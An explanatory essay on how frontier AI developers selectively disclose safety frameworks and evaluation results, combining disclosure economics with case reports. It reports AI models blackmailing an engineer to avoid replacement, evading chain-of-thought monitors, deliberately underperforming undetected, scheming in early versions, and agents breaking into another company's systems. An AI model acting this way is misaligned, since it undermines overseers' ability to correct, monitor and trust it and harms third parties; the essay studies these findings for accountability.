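# Selective disclosure of frontier AI safety frameworks and evaluation results

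## What AI developers publish about safety, and how else outsiders find out

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability and are usually called frontier developers. They test their models for severe dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to break into computer systems unaided, and they publish documents about these tests and the precautions they take. No law required these documents for most of their short history, and the companies still choose most of what goes in them.

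Selective disclosure means publishing some of the relevant information and withholding the rest, for whatever reason. The reason may be good. For example, a developer that tests whether its model can explain how to make a pathogen should not publish the answers. But developers can also withhold trade secrets or embarrassing results, and a reader usually cannot tell which kind of information is missing.

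### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger action, and what it will then do. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, and the linked dangers of AI that speeds up AI research and AI that escapes human control. For the gravest harms, Google defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added protections. One level describes a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends the framework's strictest protection against theft for such a model. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk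 to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities, but this aim does not extend to the public.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and summarised it in seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026). Most of the points favour the product. For instance, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fifth point is less favourable, because Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its "chain of thought", the text a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI supervises its models partly by reading this text. When testers told Astra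 to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI added that these findings rest largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

A risk report is longer and more argumentative, and assesses the danger from all of a developer's models together, including those it has trained and may use internally but has not released to the public. Anthropic issued its first in February 2026. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, in eight numbered claims, the first being that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It then lists limitations (models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes), rates the overall risk, and ends with a review of the whole argument by Claude,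 Anthropic's own model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) put the length at 186 pages and highlighted the disclosure that Anthropic had a model, known only as Model 2, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the reports must also explain why the company continues to develop and deploy its models, so that Anthropic can signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable even while it proceeds.

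The documents depend on one another for explanation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low "rather than very low" and referred readers to the August Risk Report for most of the argument. The report explained that recent incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain.

### How a test result is meant to lead to a safeguard

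Developers call their tests evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it cheats when a task is too hard. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or some other action.

Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching a critical level. It sets an "alert threshold" below that level because full assessments happen at intervals, and a model can improve between them. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached a critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before Google releases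 the model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows such a procedure in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

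On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the level on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the test material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

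OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack tempting targets instead of doing their assigned work. It took the hardest tasks from an earlier cyber test and placed the targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. As safeguards, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring that can halt suspicious actions, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In one set of tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first.

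On OpenAI's account, its test results led to the required safeguards, but each step depended on judgement. No score on ExploitBench automatically counts as "Critical", and OpenAI itself decided that the evidence met the definition and that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google says its own assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It may also wait until a model reaches the relevant level before choosing specific protections, and may take into account that a competitor's equally capable model is already on the market with weaker ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the latest revision but argued that it still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

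### From promises to law

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes this wording and describes a later dispute about it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and some people argued that this did not break the commitment because it did not require the report to be released with the model.

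Anthropic dates the first version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page starts on 17 May 2024. That month, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the same core duties in those commitments as in later laws: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published frameworks, including Meta,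 Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

Some of this disclosure has been compulsory since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act. CSIS observes that the most demanding American bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirrored what industry already did, became law.

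Legal duties have also led to a second set of documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone checking whether OpenAI followed its framework therefore first has to decide which of the two to check against.

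### Five routes to the outside

Most of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure, which is information that a developer publishes without a legal duty to do so. A developer can disclose quickly, as OpenAI did when it published its notice on 7 August, the day after it reached its conclusion about Astra and nearly four weeks before it released the model. But the developer also controls the timing and wording, and can choose to wait.

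Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test its models or review its claims about risk. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. In November 2026, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Anthropic had not yet published its own analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access close to an employee's, known as embedded evaluation. Evaluators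 see far more than the public does, but on terms they agree with the company, which can allow the company to remove material.

A leak is information that reaches the public without the organisation's authorisation. In 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses the bill and the public reply to its critics from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company does not get to edit a leaked document for publication, but the leaker chooses what to release, and outsiders often cannot see the rest of the file.

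Official disclosure comes from a regulator, legislature, court or other government body, or from a company that is legally required to disclose. Examples include the frameworks that SB 53 now requires developers to publish and the S-1, the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its planned sale of shares. An S-1 must describe the business's risks to potential investors, so its readers and legal stakes differ from those of a system card.

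Finally, outsiders can learn about a safety failure from its victims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the breach to an unreleased model. According to the dates in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim can describe what happened to its own systems without the developer's permission, but it cannot see the training or the test that triggered the attack.

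### Who the outsiders are, and what to ask of a source

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers bear the consequences of frontier AI systems but have little means of scrutinising them. A business that lets a model write its software or handle its customers' data needs to know whether the promised protections exist and how often they fail. Researchers need enough detail about the conditions of each test to judge whether the developer has interpreted the result correctly, and Brundage and colleagues find that public documents rarely provide it. Legislators need to know what is coming early enough to act, and whether companies keep their promises. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two writers on AI governance quoted in Transformer, hold that deliberate regulation is impossible while the public and even many experts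 have no idea what the companies are building. Investors care about some of the same facts because a model that crosses a threshold may reach the market late or with restrictions, as Astra did.

All of them can put the same four questions to any source, whether a system card or a leak.

Some gaps in what AI developers publish are visible to readers. The contents page of Anthropic's first risk report, for example, lists an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted", meaning that specified information was removed before publication. Readers cannot detect unmarked omissions from the report itself. After reading the August report, thezvi praised Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* for revealing alarming things that it had no duty to reveal, but his approval was conditional on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

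Accuracy matters for developers' judgements as much as for their numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same risk report was published on 14 August but covered models as they stood on 15 July. That delay is short by the standards of company reporting, but these systems change weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

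Even the best-placed outsiders face limits when they check what AI developers publish about safety. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also acknowledged, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

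## What a reader can infer when the author chose what to release

Someone reading a system card is in much the same position as a customer listening to a salesman, because the developer knows more about how the model performed and has chosen which facts to mention. Economists worked out much of the logic of such situations in the early 1980s, with salesmen and company managers in mind. Their results help show when a reader can trust a selective document and when its omissions should count against its author.

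### How much a statement is worth

A statement is evidence that a developer has no problem only if developers with a problem are less likely to make it than developers without one. Readers can quantify this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a reader, before opening a system card, thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Among 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed it and 800 have not. Suppose also that developers whose models have not crossed it say "not crossed" 95% of the time and otherwise say nothing, perhaps because their tests are unfinished. That makes 760 true statements. The reader also needs to know how often the developers of the other 200 models say "not crossed". They could say it honestly, because a weak test can miss a capability and a hopeful analyst can explain away an ambiguous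 result.

If these developers say "not crossed" 60% of the time, they add 120 false statements to the 760 true ones. The chance that a developer who makes the statement has crossed the threshold is then 120 in 880, or about 14%, which is not much below the original 20%. If they say it only 10% of the time, 20 of the 780 statements are false, and the chance falls to about 3%. If they say it 95% of the time, as often as everyone else, the chance stays at 20%, so the reader learns nothing from the statement even though it is true 80% of the time.

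A developer's silence is also evidence about whether its model crossed a threshold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models crossed one, and their developers still say "not crossed" 60% of the time. The other 80 stay silent, compared with 40 developers whose models did not cross, so silence raises the probability of a crossed threshold from 20% to about 67%. The reader's estimates must still average 20% across all 1,000 models, so if "not crossed" lowers the estimate, its absence must raise it.

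How much a developer's silence should alarm a reader depends on how often developers stay silent for innocent reasons, such as having cautious lawyers. If developers with and without a problem both said nothing 40% of the time, neither silence nor a statement would change the reader's estimate of whether a developer had a problem.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, and the percentages are only illustrative. They do suggest that asking what the developer would have published if the result had been bad is more useful than asking whether it is sincere. "Not crossed" is more informative when an outside evaluator has access to the same result, or when false statements carry a penalty, because it is then harder for the developer to make that statement when it is untrue.

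### Why silence should unravel

If readers always drew the right conclusion from silence, developers would have little reason to stay silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing or give a minimum, such as "at least three", but may not lie.

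A seller with three apples in the box earns more by saying "at least three" than by keeping quiet, so buyers conclude that a silent seller's box is empty. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller can do no better than to reveal the exact number.

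The argument is known as unravelling, and an example shows why. Suppose developers' safety results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and every developer wants readers to think its result is as good as possible. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. The remaining silent developers then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by publishing too. The average among the silent falls to 0.125 and keeps falling until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

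Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. If AI developers were in this position, governments could rely on a law against false statements and would not need to compel publication.

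Grossman explicitly assumed that sellers tell the truth, that disclosure costs them nothing, and that buyers can check their claims afterwards for free. He contrasted checkable facts, such as which medical school a doctor attended, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which patients cannot check, mainly because "best" has no precise meaning. He also assumed that buyers know the seller has the information and expect the worst if the seller stays silent. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he called this an extreme form of the assumption that claims can be checked.

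### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) examines what firms disclose when publishing is costly to them, for example because competitors can use the information. In a simplified version of his argument, developers' results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing has a cost c in the same units. Developers with results below some cut-off t stay silent, so readers who know this estimate their results at t/2, the midpoint between 0 and t. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with t − c, and silence, which leaves it with t/2, so t = 2c.

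With a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent. A developer with a result of 0.19, for example, stays silent because readers will assume its result is 0.1, while publishing would leave it with only 0.09. With a cost of 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer gains by publishing. Silence is still somewhat bad news until every developer is silent, but readers can no longer tell a very bad result from one that was just not worth the cost of publishing.

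The downsides of disclosure give developers a respectable reason to withhold material, and Sam McCandlish gave this reason for Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. A reader who believes the downsides are serious should judge the redactions less harshly. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reason, and outsiders usually can't check it without seeing the material.

Some reasons to withhold a passage depend more on its subject than on the result it reports. A developer would withhold the details of a pathogen test whether its model had done well or badly, so readers can infer almost nothing from their absence. Readers can infer more if the developer also withholds the overall result, which it could usually state without helping anyone make a weapon.

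### When nobody knows whether there is a result

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) showed that a firm can stay silent even when publishing is free, if readers are unsure whether it has anything to publish. A developer with a bad test result can therefore withhold it, because readers can't tell that developer from one that never ran the test.

Suppose again that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q be the chance that a developer has one. A developer with no result cannot prove that it has none. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of developer. A share 1 − q has no result, and readers should expect its models to be average, at 0.5. A further share qt has a result below the cut-off t and is hiding it, and these results average t/2. The estimate that readers attach to silence is the weighted average of the two:

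[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

By the same calculation, a fraction √(1 − q) of all developers are silent, and a fraction 1 − √(1 − q) of the silent ones are hiding something.

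| Chance that the developer has a result | Cut-off below which it hides the result | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When readers see at most an even chance that a test took place, developers can hide the worst two-fifths of results, and most developers who stay silent have no result to hide. The hidden share falls slowly as readers become more confident, and is still almost a quarter when they are 90% sure. Developers disclose nearly everything, as in the box of apples example, only when readers are almost certain that a result exists.

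A framework that commits a developer to run a named test on every new model helps readers even if it doesn't promise to publish the outcome, because they can be more confident that a result exists. If the framework says only that the developer tests "where appropriate", a missing result may just mean that the test wasn't run. A visible redaction, such as the missing appendix in Anthropic's first risk report, also shows that the withheld material exists.

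Dye's argument takes q as given, but a developer decides which tests to run. A developer that expects a bad result may choose not to test if it thinks readers will punish silence once they know a test took place. Readers' suspicion can then leave them with less information, unless someone else runs the test or requires it.

A reader may also not know how many results there are. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that every unreported piece is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer has to know how much data there was to make this correction. Suppose that a developer publishes its three best scores from tests on which any score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it ran three tests, the published scores will average about 0.5. If it ran 20, they will average about 0.9,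 although the model is no safer. Milgrom suggested studying the case in which nobody can verify the amount of data, but did not analyse it.

### When nobody can check the claim

Much of what developers publish is hard for readers to verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify, which economists call cheap talk. They found that such messages can convey some information but become vaguer as the interests of sender and reader diverge.

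In their standard example, the truth lies between 0 and 1, the reader wants to estimate it accurately, and the sender wants an estimate slightly above the truth. If the sender wants it 0.1 higher, it can credibly convey only whether the truth is below or above 0.3. The reader estimates 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. A sender for whom the truth is exactly 0.3 would like the reader to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A finer scale would fail because senders would exaggerate and readers would stop believing them. No message conveys anything if the sender wants an estimate 0.25 or more above the truth, or simply wants the highest estimate it can get.

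Readers mostly cannot check claims such as "the safeguards are sufficient" or "the risk is low". Developers do share some interests with their readers, since a disaster would hurt them too, and on Crawford and Sobel's account a party in that position can credibly convey about as much as a few broad grades. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment as low "rather than very low" is such a grade, and it deserves some weight because the company moved it in the unflattering direction. Readers would have little reason to trust the apparent precision of an estimate given to two decimal places if nobody could check how the company had arrived at it.

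### How people respond to silence

Unravelling depends on sceptical readers, and experiments suggest that many people aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a laboratory game in which a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then has to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything.

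The experimenters also asked the players what they believed. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to how that sender expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback on how they were doing. Senders seem to have hidden bad news because they expected, correctly, that many receivers would not suspect it.

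A small amount of trust is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a secret number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and senders hide only the ones and twos. Hidden numbers then average 1.5. If receivers guess 1.5, a sender with a two does better to reveal it, but if they guess 2.5, that sender does better to hide it.

A laboratory game is very different from a safety report. Professional readers of system cards have more at stake than players do, and some, like thezvi, routinely look for omissions. But the finding about feedback is discouraging, because players can learn from the outcomes of earlier rounds, while a reader of an AI safety document may never discover what its author left out.

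Medicine offers a rare case in which researchers discovered what had been withheld. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. They then submit the results, including raw data, and the FDA's statisticians run their own checks. A company therefore cannot easily drop a disappointing trial from this record or change what the trial was meant to measure.

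The record contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive (51%), and the companies or their researchers published all but one of these. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues considered positive, and only three were published in a form that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who relied on the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did.

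The 11 articles were misleading even without false data because each emphasized a favourable result other than the main planned one, which was not statistically significant in any of the trials. Nine articles omitted the planned result, and two gave it less prominence.

These counts provide real values for the kind of calculation that opened this section. Of the trials the FDA judged positive, 97% were published as positive, as were 31% of the others. A published positive result was therefore some evidence that the FDA had also judged the trial positive, since this was true of 37 of the 48 (77%), compared with 51% of all trials. The absence of a publication was much stronger evidence, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were not positive. A reader who knew that a particular trial had taken place but could find no article about it could have been almost certain that its result was not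 positive. Most doctors had no list of the trials, so they could not tell which ones were missing.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit their articles or the journals had rejected them. There is little of this ambiguity with AI safety documents, because developers publish them on their own websites and don't need an editor's approval.

Publication habits can also change. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately in print, as were seven of the 15 others. By their count, accurate reporting of trials that were not positive had risen from 11% to 47%. By then, medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007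 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues thought it reasonable to attribute much of the improvement to these rules, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect. The study covers too few drugs, all from one class, to settle the matter, but it fits Dye's argument that bad results become harder to hide once outsiders know that a test took place.

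### How AI safety documents compare

AI developers' documents only partly meet the condition of free verification. If a model is on public sale and the test is public, an outsider can rerun the test, so a developer that invented its score would risk exposure. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the simulation based on its internal coding tasks, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

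Even a true score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers obtained it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside organisations between October 2023 and February 2025. It marked each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine kinds of detail. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. These marks are for reporting, so a low one doesn't mean that the testing was bad, but it does mean that a reader could not tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or from evaluators with too little time. The much longer risk reports of 2026 came after this survey and may well do better.

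The condition that disclosure be free does not hold, because publishing results can reveal commercial secrets or dangerous knowledge. AI documents fall somewhere in the middle of Dye's scale of how much readers know about whether results exist. Frameworks name the main risks that a developer tests for, so a system card with nothing on cyber attacks would look odd. But developers do not register each evaluation with a regulator before running it, as drug companies do with their trials. They can also rerun a test with different instructions or software tools far more easily than a drug company can repeat a trial, and readers rarely know how many versions preceded the published one.

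Readers also have to be able to penalize silence. Grossman's buyers do this by paying less for a box with no label. A business buying a model to write software may not care whether the system card omits a test for covert sabotage, and so will pay the same price either way. A researcher who does care may not be a customer, and so may have no purchase to withhold. A regulator or a large investor has more influence, if it notices the omission.

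A missing score on a hacking test is hard to interpret because audiences disagree about whether a high score is good. A high score attracts customers who want a capable model and worries people who fear attacks, so a developer might leave out a low score because it is embarrassing or a high one because it is alarming. Before readers can assume the worst about a missing score, they have to work out which audience the developer had in mind.

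## The case for letting developers decide what to publish

Developers make most of the arguments for letting them decide what to publish. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of the arguments are good. Google made several of them to the White House science office in March 2025, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information*. It described model cards as "already an industry norm" and suggested that officials encourage them. But it wanted the US government to oppose any compulsory disclosure that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or give attackers a "roadmap" around a model's protections.

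### Developers know where to look

One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 attracted wide press attention. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not share them.

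Anthropic's framework at the time called for tests on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. The blackmail test came from a separate, broader assessment of the model's goals and honesty, which Anthropic first ran with Opus 4 and called a pilot. A legislator listing compulsory tests a year earlier would probably not have thought of it.

Lists of tests also go out of date. Anthropic (2026) gave biological weapons as an example when it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

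Developers can also report and correct themselves faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule, as OpenAI's early notice about Astra showed. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests on 9 September, six days after publication. It added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. However, people who read the card on release day did not see the fuller warning.

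The developers' own statements suggest that their knowledge has limits. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its biological threshold, and Google told the White House that a model's original developer often has "little to no visibility" into how other businesses use it. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, says the best available outside reviewers probably have more expertise than the internal teams at many or most frontier companies. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them design tests and write the first draft, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone what to publish.

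### Findings that would help attackers

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal innovation department, ISED, recommends "selective disclosure". ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives anyone who tests AI systems, including developers, guidance on three kinds of material they may need to withhold.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons. They should also withhold details of successful "jailbreaks", instructions that make a model ignore its safeguards, because attackers could use them. And they should withhold a large share of their test questions, even harmless ones, since a later model may learn the answers in training and then score well without being more capable.

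All three concern the design of a test. The guidance gives evaluators much less room to withhold results, and it makes maximum transparency the default. An evaluator who cannot publish a dangerous set of questions should still explain how they wrote and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. They can give more detail to governments, or to the developer whose model has the flaw. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer and say how uncertain the result is. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions might run from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

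A developer that followed this advice would withhold a working jailbreak but could still report how often jailbreaks succeeded. The advice therefore offers little support for withholding a bad result.

Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether a developer is following the advice. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that its author calls speculative in places, accepts several reasons for secrecy, including the risk that a preliminary finding will cause a false alarm. But it also describes "safety hoarding", in which companies keep important safety research to themselves for commercial reasons. A company might want to be known as the only safe one. It might have found a protection that it considers too expensive to use, and expect criticism if others learn of it. Or it might not want to draw attention to a problem it hasn't solved. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the author that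 work describing a problem without a solution was much harder to publish there. The author thinks that innocent explanations, such as a lack of time, probably account for most unpublished safety work.

### Trade secrets and redactions

Commercial secrecy is a more awkward argument because it mainly benefits the company, not the public. It still has some force, since safety research costs money and developers would have less reason to pay for it if they had to give rivals every result. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions to METR's assessment in November 2026.

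Anthropic lists four reasons it may redact a risk report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Unless the company gives the reason for each redaction, readers cannot know which applied. Intellectual property covers the widest range of material, since almost any detail of how a model works could interest a competitor.

Redwood Research proposes that each company publish a policy limiting redactions to dangerous information and intellectual property with little bearing on risk. The company would flag any redaction that hid something important for judging the danger. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would read the full text and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they removed key evidence.

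Anthropic's policy requires outside review of risk reports in certain circumstances, by experts who see the full text or something close to it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, to request such a review and to approve the reviewers, though the company still selects them. But if reviewers can read the passages withheld from the public, the public no longer has to rely entirely on the company's word about why they were withheld.

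### Why an admission counts for more than a reassurance

The best evidence that developers' discretion can work is that they have published some unflattering information about their own products. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) point out in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms have an incentive to reveal favourable information about the risks of their products and suppress the rest, because bad news reduces demand. Readers therefore have much more reason to discount favourable disclosures than unfavourable ones, since few companies would invent a fault in something they are trying to sell.

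The previous section's example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous problem. If 30% of their developers admit it, and 1% of the other developers report one by mistake after misreading a test, readers see 60 true admissions and 8 false ones. An admission then raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 88%, whereas a statement that there was no problem lowered it only to 14% in the earlier example.

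The Opus 4 card contains several admissions besides the blackmail test. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to examine an early version of the model. Apollo advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally" because it schemed and deceived at such high rates, and Anthropic published the advice. Anthropic also disclosed that early versions would readily plan terrorist attacks when told to, and that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It said it had largely fixed that problem before release.

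OpenAI's statement about Astra was damaging in a different way. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this protection had weakened in Astra, its flagship model. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI had found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

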